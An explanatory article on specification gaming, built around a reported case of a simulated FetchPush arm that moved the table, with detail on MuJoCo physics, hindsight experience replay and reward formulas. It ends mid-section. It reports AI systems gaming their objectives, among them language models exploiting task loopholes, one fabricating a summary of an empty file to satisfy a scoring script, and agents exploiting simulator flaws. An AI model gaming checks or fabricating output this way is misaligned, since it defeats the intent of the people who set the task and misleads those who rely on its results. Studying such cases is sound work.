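# Simulated robot arms that moved the table or forced a disabled gripper open

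## How a simulated table-top task is built and scored

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a task's stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where designers often write an objective as a formula and have a computer search for behaviour that scores well on it. Two short reports about simulated robot arms often serve as examples. In one, an arm trained to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. In the other, an arm with a disabled gripper struck a box in a way that forced the fingers open, then held the box.

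In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Krakovna's earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a public list of cases in 2018, limits the category to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. For example, an arm that pushes a block halfway to its target and stops has failed at the task, but this does not count as specification gaming.

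Researchers now apply the term "specification gaming" well beyond robots. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. They gave language models eight kinds of task, each with a loophole, and every frontier model they tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of them. In one task, a file that should have held an article was empty, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary in the format that the scoring script checked for.

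### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects will move. One of the best known in robotics is MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and released as open source in 2022. The user lists everything in the simulated world in a text file called the model file. MuJoCo's *Overview* explains that the main entries in this file are bodies. Each body has mass and a resistance to being turned, and the user defines its outline by attaching shapes such as boxes, spheres and cylinders. The bodies form a tree. Its root is a body called the world, and every other body has a parent.

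A joint defines how a body can move relative to its parent. A hinge allows rotation about an axis, a slide allows motion along a line, a ball joint allows rotation in any direction, and a free joint lets a body move and rotate without restriction. In MuJoCo, joints add freedom, and a body without one is welded to its parent, whereas physics engines for games usually start with every body loose and use joints to restrict movement. A robot arm is a chain of bodies connected by joints, and a loose block is a single body with a free joint. Actuators, the simulated counterparts of motors, turn control numbers into forces on the joints.

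Time passes in small steps of length *h*. At each step the program adds up the forces from actuators, gravity and contacts, works out the acceleration *a*, and updates the velocity *v* and position *q*. In the simplest scheme that MuJoCo's *Computation* describes as standard, the update is

*v*(*t* + *h*) = *v*(*t*) + *h* × *a*(*t*)

*q*(*t* + *h*) = *q*(*t*) + *h* × *v*(*t* + *h*)

MuJoCo calculates the new position from the new velocity. If a block at rest accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, then after one step of 0.002 seconds its speed is 0.002 metres per second and it has moved four thousandths of a millimetre. The user has to find a step length that suits the model, because too long a step makes the simulation unstable and too short a step wastes computing time. At every step MuJoCo also computes where each body is in the world frame, the coordinate system whose *x*, *y* and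 *z* are measured from a fixed point in the simulated room.

Bodies that aren't connected by a joint can still affect each other by touching. A collision detector finds shapes that meet or overlap. For each contact, the simulator computes a force that pushes the two surfaces apart and a friction force that opposes sliding along them. The friction force can be at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. MuJoCo's documentation describes the coefficient as the slope above which a flat object begins to slip under gravity. With a coefficient of 0.5, a block stays put on a ramp that rises one metre for every two metres along the ground, an angle of about 27 degrees. On a level table, the same block starts to slide when pushed sideways with a force greater than half its weight.

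MuJoCo relaxes this idealisation. In its model of contact, a harder push against a constraint always produces a larger acceleration. This makes the equations quicker to solve, but it also means that friction never holds an object perfectly still, so an object under a steady sideways load creeps. The user can reduce how much a block creeps on a simulated table by changing settings, or suppress the creep with an optional extra calculation that may make the simulation less robust.

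### Controllers and the search for good ones

A controller sends commands to the arm, and the simulator computes the effects of the forces on the arm. In reinforcement learning, a controller is usually called a policy, a rule that turns the robot's current sensor readings into an action. After each action, the simulator advances and the controller receives new sensor readings and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh starting arrangement to a cut-off.

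In the opening chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the learner's sole objective as maximizing total reward over the long run. The designer may picture an arm neatly pushing a block across a table, but any part of that picture that affects neither the reward nor the simulated world has no influence on the controller that training produces.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by recording which states the robot passed through, which actions it took and what reward followed. Most versions use this record to estimate how much future reward each state or action is worth, so they can credit particular moves. The learner also has to explore by trying new actions, because it cannot otherwise discover that they lead to reward. An arm in training will therefore make many movements that no designer would have thought to demonstrate.

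Evolutionary search runs each controller through a whole trial without changing it, scores it, and carries the best scorers into the next round along with randomly altered copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the ingredients of this process as copying, variation and selection. In engineering work, selection usually follows a fitness function, a formula for which outcomes the researcher prefers. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher might measure how far each candidate gets before it falls and breed from those that got farthest. Individual moves are not scored separately, and Sutton and Barto point out that a winning controller even gets credit for moves it never made during the trial.

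The difference affects how fast each method learns and what data it needs. Neither method protects against a badly chosen formula, since a reward and a fitness function can both leave out something the designer took for granted. Lehman and colleagues collected enough such stories to give misspecified fitness functions their own category.

### FetchPush

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI had built on MuJoCo. One of them, FetchPush, uses a model of Fetch, a commercial robot with a seven-joint arm and a gripper with two parallel fingers. The robot stands in front of a table with a box on it and has to move the box to a given spot on the table top. The designers locked the fingers so that the gripper could not grasp the box.

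The task is still in use, and the Farama Foundation maintains it as part of a software library called Gymnasium-Robotics. The current version is v4, although the code examples in the documentation, Farama's *Push*, still refer to v3. Version 3 fixed the reset command that begins each episode, which had not properly restored the simulator's internal state, and v4 made the starting arrangement match its published description. In *Planning for Change*, Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026) trained controllers on FetchPush to study how an arm performs when the target moves or the table's friction varies from place to place.

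An action in FetchPush consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three specify a small displacement of the gripper along *x*, *y* and *z*, and MuJoCo computes the joint positions needed to produce it. The fourth normally opens or closes the gripper, but the gripper is locked shut in this task. The environment applies each action for 20 simulator steps of 0.002 seconds, so the controller acts 25 times a second. An episode lasts 50 actions, or two seconds of simulated time. Reaching the target early does not end the episode, because the arm must also keep the block there.

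Each episode starts with the gripper above the table at the same point, *x* = 1.3419 and *y* = 0.7491 metres in global coordinates. The environment places the block by adding a random offset of up to 0.15 metres in either direction along each of these two axes, and draws again until the block is more than 0.1 metres from the gripper horizontally. It places the target with offsets of the same size from the same starting point, but without the minimum distance. Block and target both start at a height of 0.42 metres, on the table top. (One line of the documentation mentions targets in mid-air, which contradicts the rest of the page.)

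Within these ranges, the block and target can be at most about 0.42 metres apart, at opposite corners of a square with sides of 0.3 metres. The published rules don't prevent them from starting close together, so some episodes begin with the block already close enough to the target to count as a success. Based on the areas involved, this happens in fewer than one in eleven episodes.

### The two reward formulas

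Both of Farama's rewards start from the straight-line distance *d* between the block and the target:

*d* = √[(*x*_block − *x*_target)² + (*y*_block − *y*_target)² + (*z*_block − *z*_target)²]

The default is a sparse reward, which depends only on whether the block has reached the goal:

*r* = 0 if *d* < 0.05 metres, and *r* = −1 otherwise

The alternative is a dense reward, which changes with the remaining distance:

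*r* = −*d*

Suppose the block starts at (1.24, 0.70, 0.42) and the target is at (1.36, 0.86, 0.42). The gaps along the three axes are 0.12, 0.16 and 0 metres, so *d* is 0.20 metres. The sparse reward is −1 and the dense reward is −0.20. If the arm pushes the block halfway to the target, the sparse reward is still −1, but the dense reward rises to −0.10. At a distance of 0.04 metres, the sparse reward becomes 0 and the dense reward is −0.04. Over a full episode, the sparse total ranges from −50, if the block never reaches the target, to 0.

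The choice between sparse and dense rewards also affects how well the definitions of specification gaming apply. With the sparse reward, a controller satisfies the specification at a definite point. Because the dense reward has no such point, only better and worse scores, the two-part test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fits it better than the 2020 wording does.

A sparse reward is hard to learn from because an untrained arm receives −1 at almost every step, whatever it does. OpenAI released the tasks with code for hindsight experience replay (HER), a method that addresses this problem. After a failed attempt, HER stores the experience again with a substitute goal, usually a position the block reached later in the same episode. The attempt counts as a success for that goal, so the arm can learn from it. After enough substitutions, the arm can move the block to many different places,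 including the ones the designer asks for.

Plappert and colleagues compared the two rewards with and without HER, using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm for continuous movements. Training on FetchPush took 4.75 million actions, or about 53 hours of simulated time. HER with the sparse reward did best on every Fetch task except plain reaching, which all the combinations solved easily. Without HER, the dense reward was typically easier to learn from. Plappert and colleagues suggest that HER favours the sparse reward because a yes-or-no outcome is simpler to predict than a distance, and because a dense reward encourages the learner to close the distance directly even where a less direct strategy would work better.

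Other researchers write their own reward formulas. The dense reward in FetchPush stays constant until the block moves, so it doesn't help the arm find the block. To fix this, Saxena and colleagues also subtract the distance from the gripper to the block. They add a bonus of 2 when the block is within 0.05 metres of the target. Their controllers reached high success rates under the conditions in which they had trained.

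Farama's two formulas use only the positions of the block and the target, so the score at any moment doesn't depend on how the block got there. Plappert and colleagues report that trained arms usually mix pushing with rolling, although the task is called pushing. The documentation labels the block's position as global, and the environment computes the target from the gripper's global starting point, so both positions are in the world frame. The controller receives the target's coordinates and 25 other numbers that describe the gripper and the block, but it doesn't receive the table's position.

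## The report of an arm that moved the table

The table case comes from a 2018 post by a user named Chopra on GitHub, where OpenAI published the code of Gym, its library of training tasks. The post, issue 920 in Gym's public list of problems and questions, concerns FetchPush-v0, an early version of the block-pushing task. Matthew Rahtz passed it on to Krakovna, whose list of cases has a one-sentence entry about it. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of that list, describes an arm "trained using hindsight experience replay" that was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table and reached the goal "by moving the table itself".

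OpenAI had only recently released the task, in February 2018. *Ingredients for robotics research* announced it as one of eight simulated environments, four for the Fetch robot and four for a robot hand. The release included code for HER, so anyone with a MuJoCo licence could repeat the combination that the entry describes. It is unclear whether Chopra used OpenAI's code or wrote a separate version. Krakovna published the list on 2 April 2018, in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Rahtz and Krakovna were both co-authors of a post on specification gaming from DeepMind (2020).

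Krakovna's list links to the GitHub issue without quoting it. The later catalogues don't quote it either, and none of them includes a reply from Gym's maintainers. The only evidence these sources offer is therefore one sentence written by someone other than Chopra. Other entries in Krakovna's list give more evidence than this one, which has no video or reward formula. One describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another but flipped the red block over instead. That entry links to a paper and a video, and DeepMind's post explains the flaw in the reward, which depended on the height of the red block's bottom face.

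The sentence also leaves out how far the table moved. If the table shot across the room, the cause might be an error in the simulated contact forces, while a slow slide of ten centimetres under steady pressure would suggest a different cause. The entry has no count of episodes or training runs, so the arm may have moved the table on every attempt or only occasionally. The entry also has no information on whether Chopra had changed the model file. If Chopra had swapped in a lighter table, for instance, we could learn little from the result about the task that OpenAI released.

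The entry also doesn't record how the arm moved the table or how far training had progressed. The arm could have pressed on the table top and dragged it, pushed against an edge, or struck it. The simulator version is also missing, and it can matter a great deal. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* for May 2022 describe a contact parameter that had no effect in one version of Ant, a simulated walking task. When the maintainers made it possible to switch the parameter on, they found that performance was significantly worse.

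It is also unclear whether anyone changed the task in response to Chopra's post. Farama's version history for FetchPush starts at v1, so it doesn't explain how v1 differed from Chopra's v0, and none of its later entries mentions the table. Gym's maintainers have raised a task's version number after correcting its physics, as they did in 2021 for Pendulum, a task about swinging a pole upright. FetchPush may have gone from v0 to v1 for a similar reason, but the version number alone isn't enough to tell. In February 2022 the maintainers moved the robotics tasks out of Gym into a separate package, so FetchPush is no longer in the same code repository as the issue about it.

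### How the retellings differ

*Goal Misgeneralisation*, a later catalogue with entries as recent as 2023, divides each case into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. Its entry on the arm that moved the table cites Chopra's issue but changes the wording. A comment in Boing Boing's forum thread *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* keeps most of the original sentence but leaves out the training method.

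| Retelling | Training method | What the arm did | Where the target was |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | HER | Reached the goal by moving the table | A position on a table |
| *Goal Misgeneralisation* | Reinforcement learning | Moved the table rather than the block | A point on the table |
| Boing Boing | Not stated | Reached the goal by moving the table | A position on a table |

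The most important change is in the misspecified goal, which *Goal Misgeneralisation* gives as minimising the distance between the block and "the target point on the table". This may only mean that the target lay on the table top when the episode began, or it may mean that the target was part of the table and moved with it. On the second reading, moving the table would bring the block closer to the target only if the block slipped across the surface, so the arm would have needed a different method.

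Farama's documentation supports the first reading because it gives the target in global coordinates, so the score improves only if the block itself moves through the room. If the arm succeeded by moving the table, the table must have carried the block along, and "rather than the block" must mean that the arm didn't push the block directly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the documentation covers v1 to v4 and Chopra was using v0.

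*Goal Misgeneralisation* also garbles other cases, which is another reason to distrust the later wording. The older list has separate entries on a game in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves and on simulated animals that lived by eating their own young. The later catalogue describes the creatures in the suffocation game as eating their young. It also shortens an entry about a program that nudged a virtual pinball table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, leaving out the nudge except in the entry's title. The phrase about a target point on the table could easily be a compiler's paraphrase of the same kind.

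The original sentence is also imprecise. It describes the task as sliding a block, but *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the 2017 paper that introduced the training method, treats pushing and sliding as separate tasks. In OpenAI's version of the sliding task, the arm has to hit a puck so that it glides to a target beyond the arm's reach. The issue the entry cites is about FetchPush, so the entry is probably about ordinary pushing. Some retellings also blame the behaviour on a bug in Gym, but the original sentence doesn't.

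### How HER turns a failure into a success

*Hindsight Experience Replay* presents the method as a way to learn from sparse rewards without designing a more complicated formula by hand. The relabelling works as follows:

1. The environment picks a goal *g*, and the controller acts for a whole episode with *g* among its inputs.
2. After each action, the program stores a record of the observation *s*, the action *a*, the next observation *s*′, the goal *g* and the reward *r*.
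3. For some of these records, the program picks a later moment in the same episode and looks up where the block was. This position becomes a substitute goal, *g*′.
4. The program stores the record a second time with *g*′ in place of *g*, and recalculates the reward to match. The observations and the action stay the same.
5. The learning algorithm draws random batches of original and altered records, and uses them to update the controller.

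The substitution is legitimate because the reward formula works for any goal. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. DDPG, which Plappert and colleagues used on FetchPush, is off-policy.

DDPG keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*) of the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s* with goal *g*. For each record in a batch, it moves this estimate towards

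*y* = *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *g*, *a*′)

Here *a*′ is the action the controller would take next, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The controller then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If *γ* is 0.98 and the block never reaches the goal, the rewards of −1 add up to −1 ÷ (1 − 0.98), or −50. If the block stays at the goal, the estimate should be 0.

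*Hindsight Experience Replay* compares the method to an implicit curriculum. An untrained arm barely moves the block, so the first substitute goals are close to where the block started. As the arm improves, it moves the block farther, so the substitute goals spread out.

### How HER could reinforce an accident

HER is a plausible explanation for the table case, but this is an inference from how the method works, since none of the retellings describes how Chopra's arm learned to move the table.

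Suppose the table can move, and the block starts at (1.24, 0.70, 0.42) with its target 0.20 metres away at (1.36, 0.86, 0.42). Early in training, the arm's random movements press the gripper against the table. Each of nine actions shifts the table one centimetre along *x*, and the block moves with it to (1.33, 0.70, 0.42), about 0.16 metres from the target. Success requires the block to be within 0.05 metres, so each of the nine actions earns −1 and the attempt fails.

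HER then relabels the attempt with the block's final position as the goal. The first four actions still earn −1, because they leave the block at least 0.05 metres from it. The fifth brings the block to within 0.04 metres and earns 0, as does every later action. By the formula above, the fourth action has a value of −1, the third −1.98, the second about −2.94 and the first about −3.88. Leaving the block where it started has a value of −50 for the same goal. After enough such records, the controller will tend to press on the table whenever it has to move a block nine centimetres along *x*.

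If the table shifted less than 5 centimetres over the whole episode, HER would not teach the arm to move it. The block would have been close enough to the substitute goal from the start, so every action would earn a reward of 0 whether or not it moved the table. For HER to reinforce the accident, the table must have moved at least 5 centimetres during a training episode, either all at once or in smaller steps.

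Bumping the table might also be easier to learn than pushing the block. To push the block, the arm has to find it and move to the side opposite the target. The table is far larger than the block and lies beneath the area where the gripper works, so random movements are likely to hit it more often. And if the block doesn't slip on the table, the same arm movement shifts it by the same amount wherever it sits. The controller would then only need to move the table by the difference between the block's position and the target's.

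A dense reward could also reinforce a bump, but only one that brought the block closer to the target. With HER, a large enough bump in any direction counts as a success for some goal, so a learner using HER would collect useful examples of table-moving faster. But any learner whose reward depends only on the block's position could discover the behaviour, with or without HER.

The weakness in this explanation is that HER also relabels ordinary pushes, and a controller that learns both methods will tend to use whichever gets the block to the target sooner and keeps it there. FetchPush gives a reward of −1 for every action during which the block is away from the target, so a shove that carries the block past the target soon brings more penalties. Some other tasks don't penalise overshooting. In a push task from UniROS, a robotics suite that also offers a version for HER, the episode ends as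 soon as the cube reaches the goal. If Chopra's fully trained arm still moved the table, the table must have been easy to move and control. But Chopra may have been watching an arm halfway through training, in which case the behaviour might have disappeared later.

### The table is missing from the observations

According to Farama's documentation, the FetchPush controller receives 25 numbers about the gripper and the block: three coordinates for the gripper, three for the block, three for the gap between them, two for the positions of the fingers, three for the block's rotation and eleven for velocities. It also receives the target's coordinates and a second copy of the block's coordinates, which HER uses for relabelling. None of these numbers gives the table's position or velocity.

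The arm can learn to move the table even though its observations don't include the table's position. The controller gets a new reading of the block's position after every action, so it can press on the table and stop when the block reaches the target, without representing the table as a separate object. But it can't detect whether the table has moved. Moving the table also moves its edges, so the block might stay on the table in one situation and fall off in another with identical observations.

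A log of the controller's inputs has the same gap. Suppose the gripper presses on the table 20 centimetres from the block and drags the table along. The log would show the gripper and the block moving at the same velocity and staying 20 centimetres apart. In an ordinary push the velocities also match, but the gripper is right next to the block. An engineer looking for this pattern could work out that something other than the gripper was moving the block, but couldn't tell from the log that it was the table. The pattern would be harder to recognise if the arm struck the table and let it slide.

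The success rate wouldn't reveal a moving table either, because an episode counts the same whether the arm pushes the block to the target or the table carries it there. To notice the difference, someone has to watch the simulation or read the table's position from MuJoCo's internal state, as Chopra presumably did. Farama's documentation lists a fixed position for the robot's base, at (0.405, 0.48, 0) in global coordinates, but doesn't list one for the table.

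## What it takes for a table to be fixed in a simulator

A designer who calls a simulated table "fixed" may mean any of four things:

- The table has no joint connecting it to the world, so it is a static body and no force can move it.
- The table can move but is very heavy.
- The table can move, but friction or damping holds it back.
- The program sets the table's position at every step and ignores the forces on it.

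All four cases look the same in a picture of the scene. The table behaves differently in each when something pushes hard on it, and an arm in training pushes on things at random for millions of actions.

### A table without a joint

A MuJoCo body without joints is fixed only relative to its parent. *Exploring reinforcement learning techniques for discrete and continuous control tasks* (2023) describes such bodies as stiff and immovable, but a table top with no joint of its own still moves with its parent if the parent is a trolley on a slide joint. The table is a static body only if neither it nor any body between it and the world has a joint.

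NVIDIA's PhysX physics engine has a separate type for static bodies, which the *Rigid Body Overview* describes as having infinite mass. Its dynamic bodies can move in any direction unless the designer restricts them. According to *Rigid Body Dynamics*, the designer can lock movement along each of the three world axes and rotation about each, in any combination. A dynamic table with all six locks on cannot slide or turn.

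A table can also gain a joint by accident when a designer assembles a scene from several files. *dm_control* (2020), a report on software for building MuJoCo scenes, includes an example program that places models in an arena and gives each one a free joint. That suits a walking creature, but a table added by the same line of code would also be free to move.

A table with no joints stays put in MuJoCo whether its mass in the model file is 20 kg or 2,000 kg, so the mass doesn't show whether a table is static.

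### A heavy table

Mass slows a table's response to a push but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a 2,000 kg table sits on a horizontal slide joint. The joint carries the table's weight, so the table doesn't press on the floor and floor friction plays no part. A steady push of 98 newtons (N), roughly the force needed to hold up a 10 kg bag, accelerates the table at 0.049 metres per second squared. Over a two-second FetchPush episode the table travels

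½ × 0.049 × 2² ≈ 0.10 metres

That is twice the task's success tolerance of 5 centimetres. The same push would send a 20 kg table almost 10 metres.

PhysX lets the designer make a body's mass infinite by entering zero as its value. NVIDIA's example is a windmill whose blades keep turning at constant speed no matter what hits them. A body with infinite mass keeps whatever motion it already has, so a table with infinite mass stays still only if it starts still.

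PhysX also has a setting called dominance, which makes one body behave as if it were infinitely heavy towards another. NVIDIA warns that this can produce peculiar results when three bodies dominate each other in a circle. Suppose the table dominates the gripper, the gripper dominates the block and the block dominates the table. The gripper can't push the table directly, but it can do so by pressing the block against it.

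### A table held by friction or damping

Most real tables stay where they are because of friction. By the usual limit on friction, which the University of Illinois' *Friction and damping* also gives, the push needed to slide a table on a level floor is

*F* = *μ* × *m* × *g*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *m* is the table's mass and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of 0.5:

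| Mass of the table | Force needed to slide it |
|---|---|
| 20 kg | 98 N |
| 200 kg | 981 N |
| 2,000 kg | 9,810 N |

A steady push half a newton above the friction limit moves a 20 kg table 5 centimetres from rest in two seconds. For a single blow to make the table coast the same distance before friction stops it, the blow must give it a speed of 0.70 metres per second, which takes about 7,000 N if the blow lasts one simulator step of 0.002 seconds.

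These figures are for a push against the side. Dragging the table by pressing down on its top is harder, because the downward force also presses the table against the floor. If the gripper presses down with force *P*, friction lets it drag the table with at most *μ*_gripper × *P*, while the floor resists with up to *μ*_floor × (*mg* + *P*). An arm can therefore drag a freestanding table from above only if *μ*_gripper is greater than *μ*_floor. Otherwise, the gripper skids across the top however hard it presses. With a coefficient of 1 at the gripper and 0.5 at the floor, the gripper can drag a 20 kg table if it presses down with at least 196 N.

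Objects in MuJoCo creep under a steady load, so there is no sharp limit between sticking and slipping. *Lodos* (2026), which presents a simulator designed to remove this error, says that most of the simulators commonly used in robotics have it. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that MuJoCo's softened contacts can let objects glide at a distance from each other, or slip as though through a thick fluid. *CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces the gliding to a simplification that makes the contact equations fast and reliable to solve. A push well below 98 N could therefore still shift a 20 kg table. To matter in FetchPush, though, the creep would have to average about 2.5 centimetres per second, which is fast enough to see.

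Damping is a resisting force proportional to speed, so any steady push, however small, will move the table. If the damping is *b*, a steady push *F* eventually moves the table at a speed of *F* ÷ *b*. With *b* at 1,000 newtons per metre per second, a push of 98 N moves it at almost 10 centimetres per second. With *b* at 100,000, the same push moves it at about a millimetre per second, or 2 millimetres per episode. The table with the higher damping is fixed for practical purposes, but only against pushes of that size or smaller.

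A loose table can also look fixed in PhysX because of sleeping. To save computing time, PhysX stops simulating an object that has barely moved for a while. A sleeping table stays exactly where it is until an active object touches it, and then PhysX starts simulating it again.

### A table whose position the program sets

MuJoCo can fix a table in place by making it a mocap body, named after motion capture, the recording of people's movements. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage*, explain that a program sets the body's position and orientation directly. The body doesn't respond to forces, and anything that touches it has to give way.

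The PhysX equivalent is a kinematic body. At each step, PhysX moves it to the position the program requests, regardless of gravity or collisions. It can push other objects aside, but "nothing pushes it back", according to NVIDIA. A kinematic table can force a loose object deep into a wall.

A robot can't move a fixed table, but the program can, and the command it uses affects what happens to a block on top. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid-Body Simulation*, the simulator calculates a kinematic body's velocity from its successive positions and passes this motion on to objects the body hits. A table that moves this way can carry a block by friction. PhysX also has a command that teleports a body, and a teleported table passes through objects in its path without pushing them.

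An object can also change from one kind to another during an episode. Qin and colleagues simulated a robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it on a tray. Ordinary physics governed the cup except while the arm was carrying it, when the program copied the gripper's movement to the cup. All 1,000 repeats produced the same log of events. When they left the carrying to contact forces instead, they got 584 different logs.

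### How the gripper gets its force

FetchPush uses a mocap body to move the gripper. *Hindsight Experience Replay*, which used a forerunner of the task, describes the method briefly: a MuJoCo constraint moves the gripper towards the position that the controller requests. The 2017 controllers could request up to 5 centimetres along each axis per action. In outline, an action works like this:

1. The controller outputs a displacement.
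2. The program places an invisible mocap body at the gripper's current position plus the displacement.
3. A constraint called a weld pulls the gripper towards the mocap body for 20 simulator steps, and the rest of the arm follows.
4. The program measures the next displacement from wherever the gripper ended up.

A weld constrains position and rotation, which suits a task where the gripper keeps the same orientation. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same arrangement to make simulated robots follow recorded human movement. It describes the weld as soft, like a damped spring, so the robot can lag behind the mocap body.

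This arrangement can produce forces that a real arm couldn't. A real arm pushes with its motors, and each motor has a maximum torque. The weld pulls on the gripper directly, so its force depends on the constraint's settings and the size of the gap, not on the motors' limits. If the weld were a simple spring, a blocked gripper with a 5 centimetre gap would push with 98 N at a stiffness of about 2,000 newtons per metre. At 200,000 newtons per metre, it would push with about 10,000 N, enough to slide a 2,000 kg table. MuJoCo's weld is more complicated because its force also depends on the arm's inertia.

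A real robot's wheels also have to grip the floor when it pushes a table, because if it pushes with 98 N, the table pushes back with 98 N. A 100 kg robot with locked wheels and a friction coefficient of 0.5 would start to skid at about 490 N, so it couldn't slide a 2,000 kg table however strong its motors were. In the simulation, the reaction force acts on the mocap body, which the force can't move.

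*Hindsight Experience Replay* acknowledges in a footnote that this control model is "not fully physically plausible". It also reports that a controller trained this way worked on a physical Fetch robot. The robot picked up and placed a box in two of five attempts, and in all five after the controller was retrained with noise in its observations. This is good evidence that a real arm can reproduce the movements, but it provides little evidence about force, because a small box offers hardly any resistance.

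Some newer test suites rule the method out. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) requires robots to move only through their own actuators and the task's stated controllers. One of its suites also forbids the simulator from pinning a body in place or dragging it with a motion-capture constraint. The same suite bases each robot's actuators on the manufacturer's measurements, including how torque falls with speed.

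### What the model file would settle

The published descriptions of FetchPush don't specify which kind of fixed table it has. Plappert and colleagues write only that the box starts on a table in front of the robot, and don't mention a joint for the table or the robot's base. Farama's documentation gives coordinates for the base, but these could be the location of a jointless body or the starting values of three slide joints.

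The table is fixed if neither its entry in the model file nor that of any parent has a joint. Chopra's report concerns v0, and the file may have changed since, so checking a current copy would only show whether the table is fixed in the current version.

If the v0 table had a joint, the report is easy to believe. Pushing a 20 kg table across an ordinary floor takes about 98 N, which a weld can supply. A 2,000 kg table would have moved only if the weld was extremely stiff or there was very little friction.

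If the v0 table had no joint, it was a static body, and no force from the gripper could have moved it. HER couldn't have taught the arm to move it either, since the accident that HER needs to reinforce would never have happened. Several explanations would remain:

- Chopra was using a modified file in which the table was loose.
- The robot's base moved. Seen from a camera attached to the robot, a sliding base looks like a sliding table. The arm would still have had to push the block to its target.
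- The gripper sank into the table top, which MuJoCo's soft contacts allow to a small extent, and the picture gave the impression that the table was giving way.
- Some other part of the program repositioned the table, and an observer credited the arm.

Of these explanations, the modified file is the only one in which the arm actually moved the table. The other three require a mistake by Chopra or by someone who passed the report on. If the table has a joint in the v0 file, none of the four explanations is needed, so that line of the file matters more than any later retelling.

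### Other parts of the scene

Designers tend to assume that several other scene elements are fixed too, and each can move in its own way.

| Element | How it can move |
|---|---|
| Robot's base | A wheeled or sliding base can recoil when the arm pushes on something |
| Floor | The program can change its height, or give it a surface that acts as a conveyor belt |
| Container | A loose bin can slide, tip over or travel to the object that should go into it |
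| Target marker | The marker follows whatever body it belongs to, and the program can redraw it anywhere |

The floor is usually the safest thing to assume is fixed, because MuJoCo only allows the flat plane that normally serves as a floor to belong to a static body. The program can still move everything else relative to the floor. For example, when LocoMuJoCo converts human recordings into robot movements, it can subtract a constant from the robot's height for a whole recording, which has the same effect as raising the floor.

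PhysX also allows a kinematic body to have a surface velocity. The body stays where it is, but objects touching it behave as though it were moving. A table top with this setting would carry a block along while the table's recorded position stayed constant, so checking the table's position would not reveal the surface velocity.

In MuJoCo, a target marker is often a site, a labelled point that belongs to a body and moves with it. If the table moves, a site attached to the table moves with it and a site attached to the world stays still, although the two look identical at the start of an episode.

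### Movable objects in hide-and-seek and pinball

In some tasks the designers want the scenery to move. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned a point for each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' scoring was the reverse. The walls were static, but each game also had three to nine boxes and two ramps. Any player could grab these objects or lock them in place, so whether one was fixed depended on what the players had done. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

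After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders soon responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and after 380 million episodes in total they were bringing a box to one, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

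Players could ride a box because they could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If a player held the box beneath it, the two moved together. A person standing on a real box can't do this, because the push has to come from something outside the person and the box. FetchPush's mocap body likewise supplies a force that nothing in the scene has to brace against.

Moving a ramp isn't specification gaming in this game, because the designers provided ramps for the players to use. Baker and colleagues do, however, list box riding among the unwanted behaviours that exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, so the objection was to the source of the force.

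Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which the hiders had to protect food. The seekers could not act during the first half of each game, but they could still be moved, and the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The designers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

In pinball, by contrast, the rules let players move the table, up to a limit. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network that had learned to play an Atari pinball game better than human players. They mapped which parts of the screen influenced its moves and found that after long training the flippers no longer mattered. The network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table, never hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty, so that the ball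 rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely.

The network moved the table only as far as the game's rules allow. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that this is rational if only the score matters, but they also say people would consider it cheating. They mainly object that the simulated limit is too lenient. A real machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, and if an update to the game restricted nudging, the network would lose its main way of scoring.

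## Whose coordinates the goal is measured in

Whether moving the table improves an arm's score depends on whether the target is fixed in the room or moves with the table. In FetchPush the target is fixed in the room, so an arm that moves the table to carry the block there earns the same reward as one that pushes the block. If the target moved with the table, carrying the block would earn nothing, but pulling the table out from under it would earn a reward.

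### The world frame and the table frame

A frame is a set of coordinate axes with an origin. The world frame is fixed to the simulated room. The table frame has its origin at a point on the table, such as the center of the tabletop, and moves and turns with the table.

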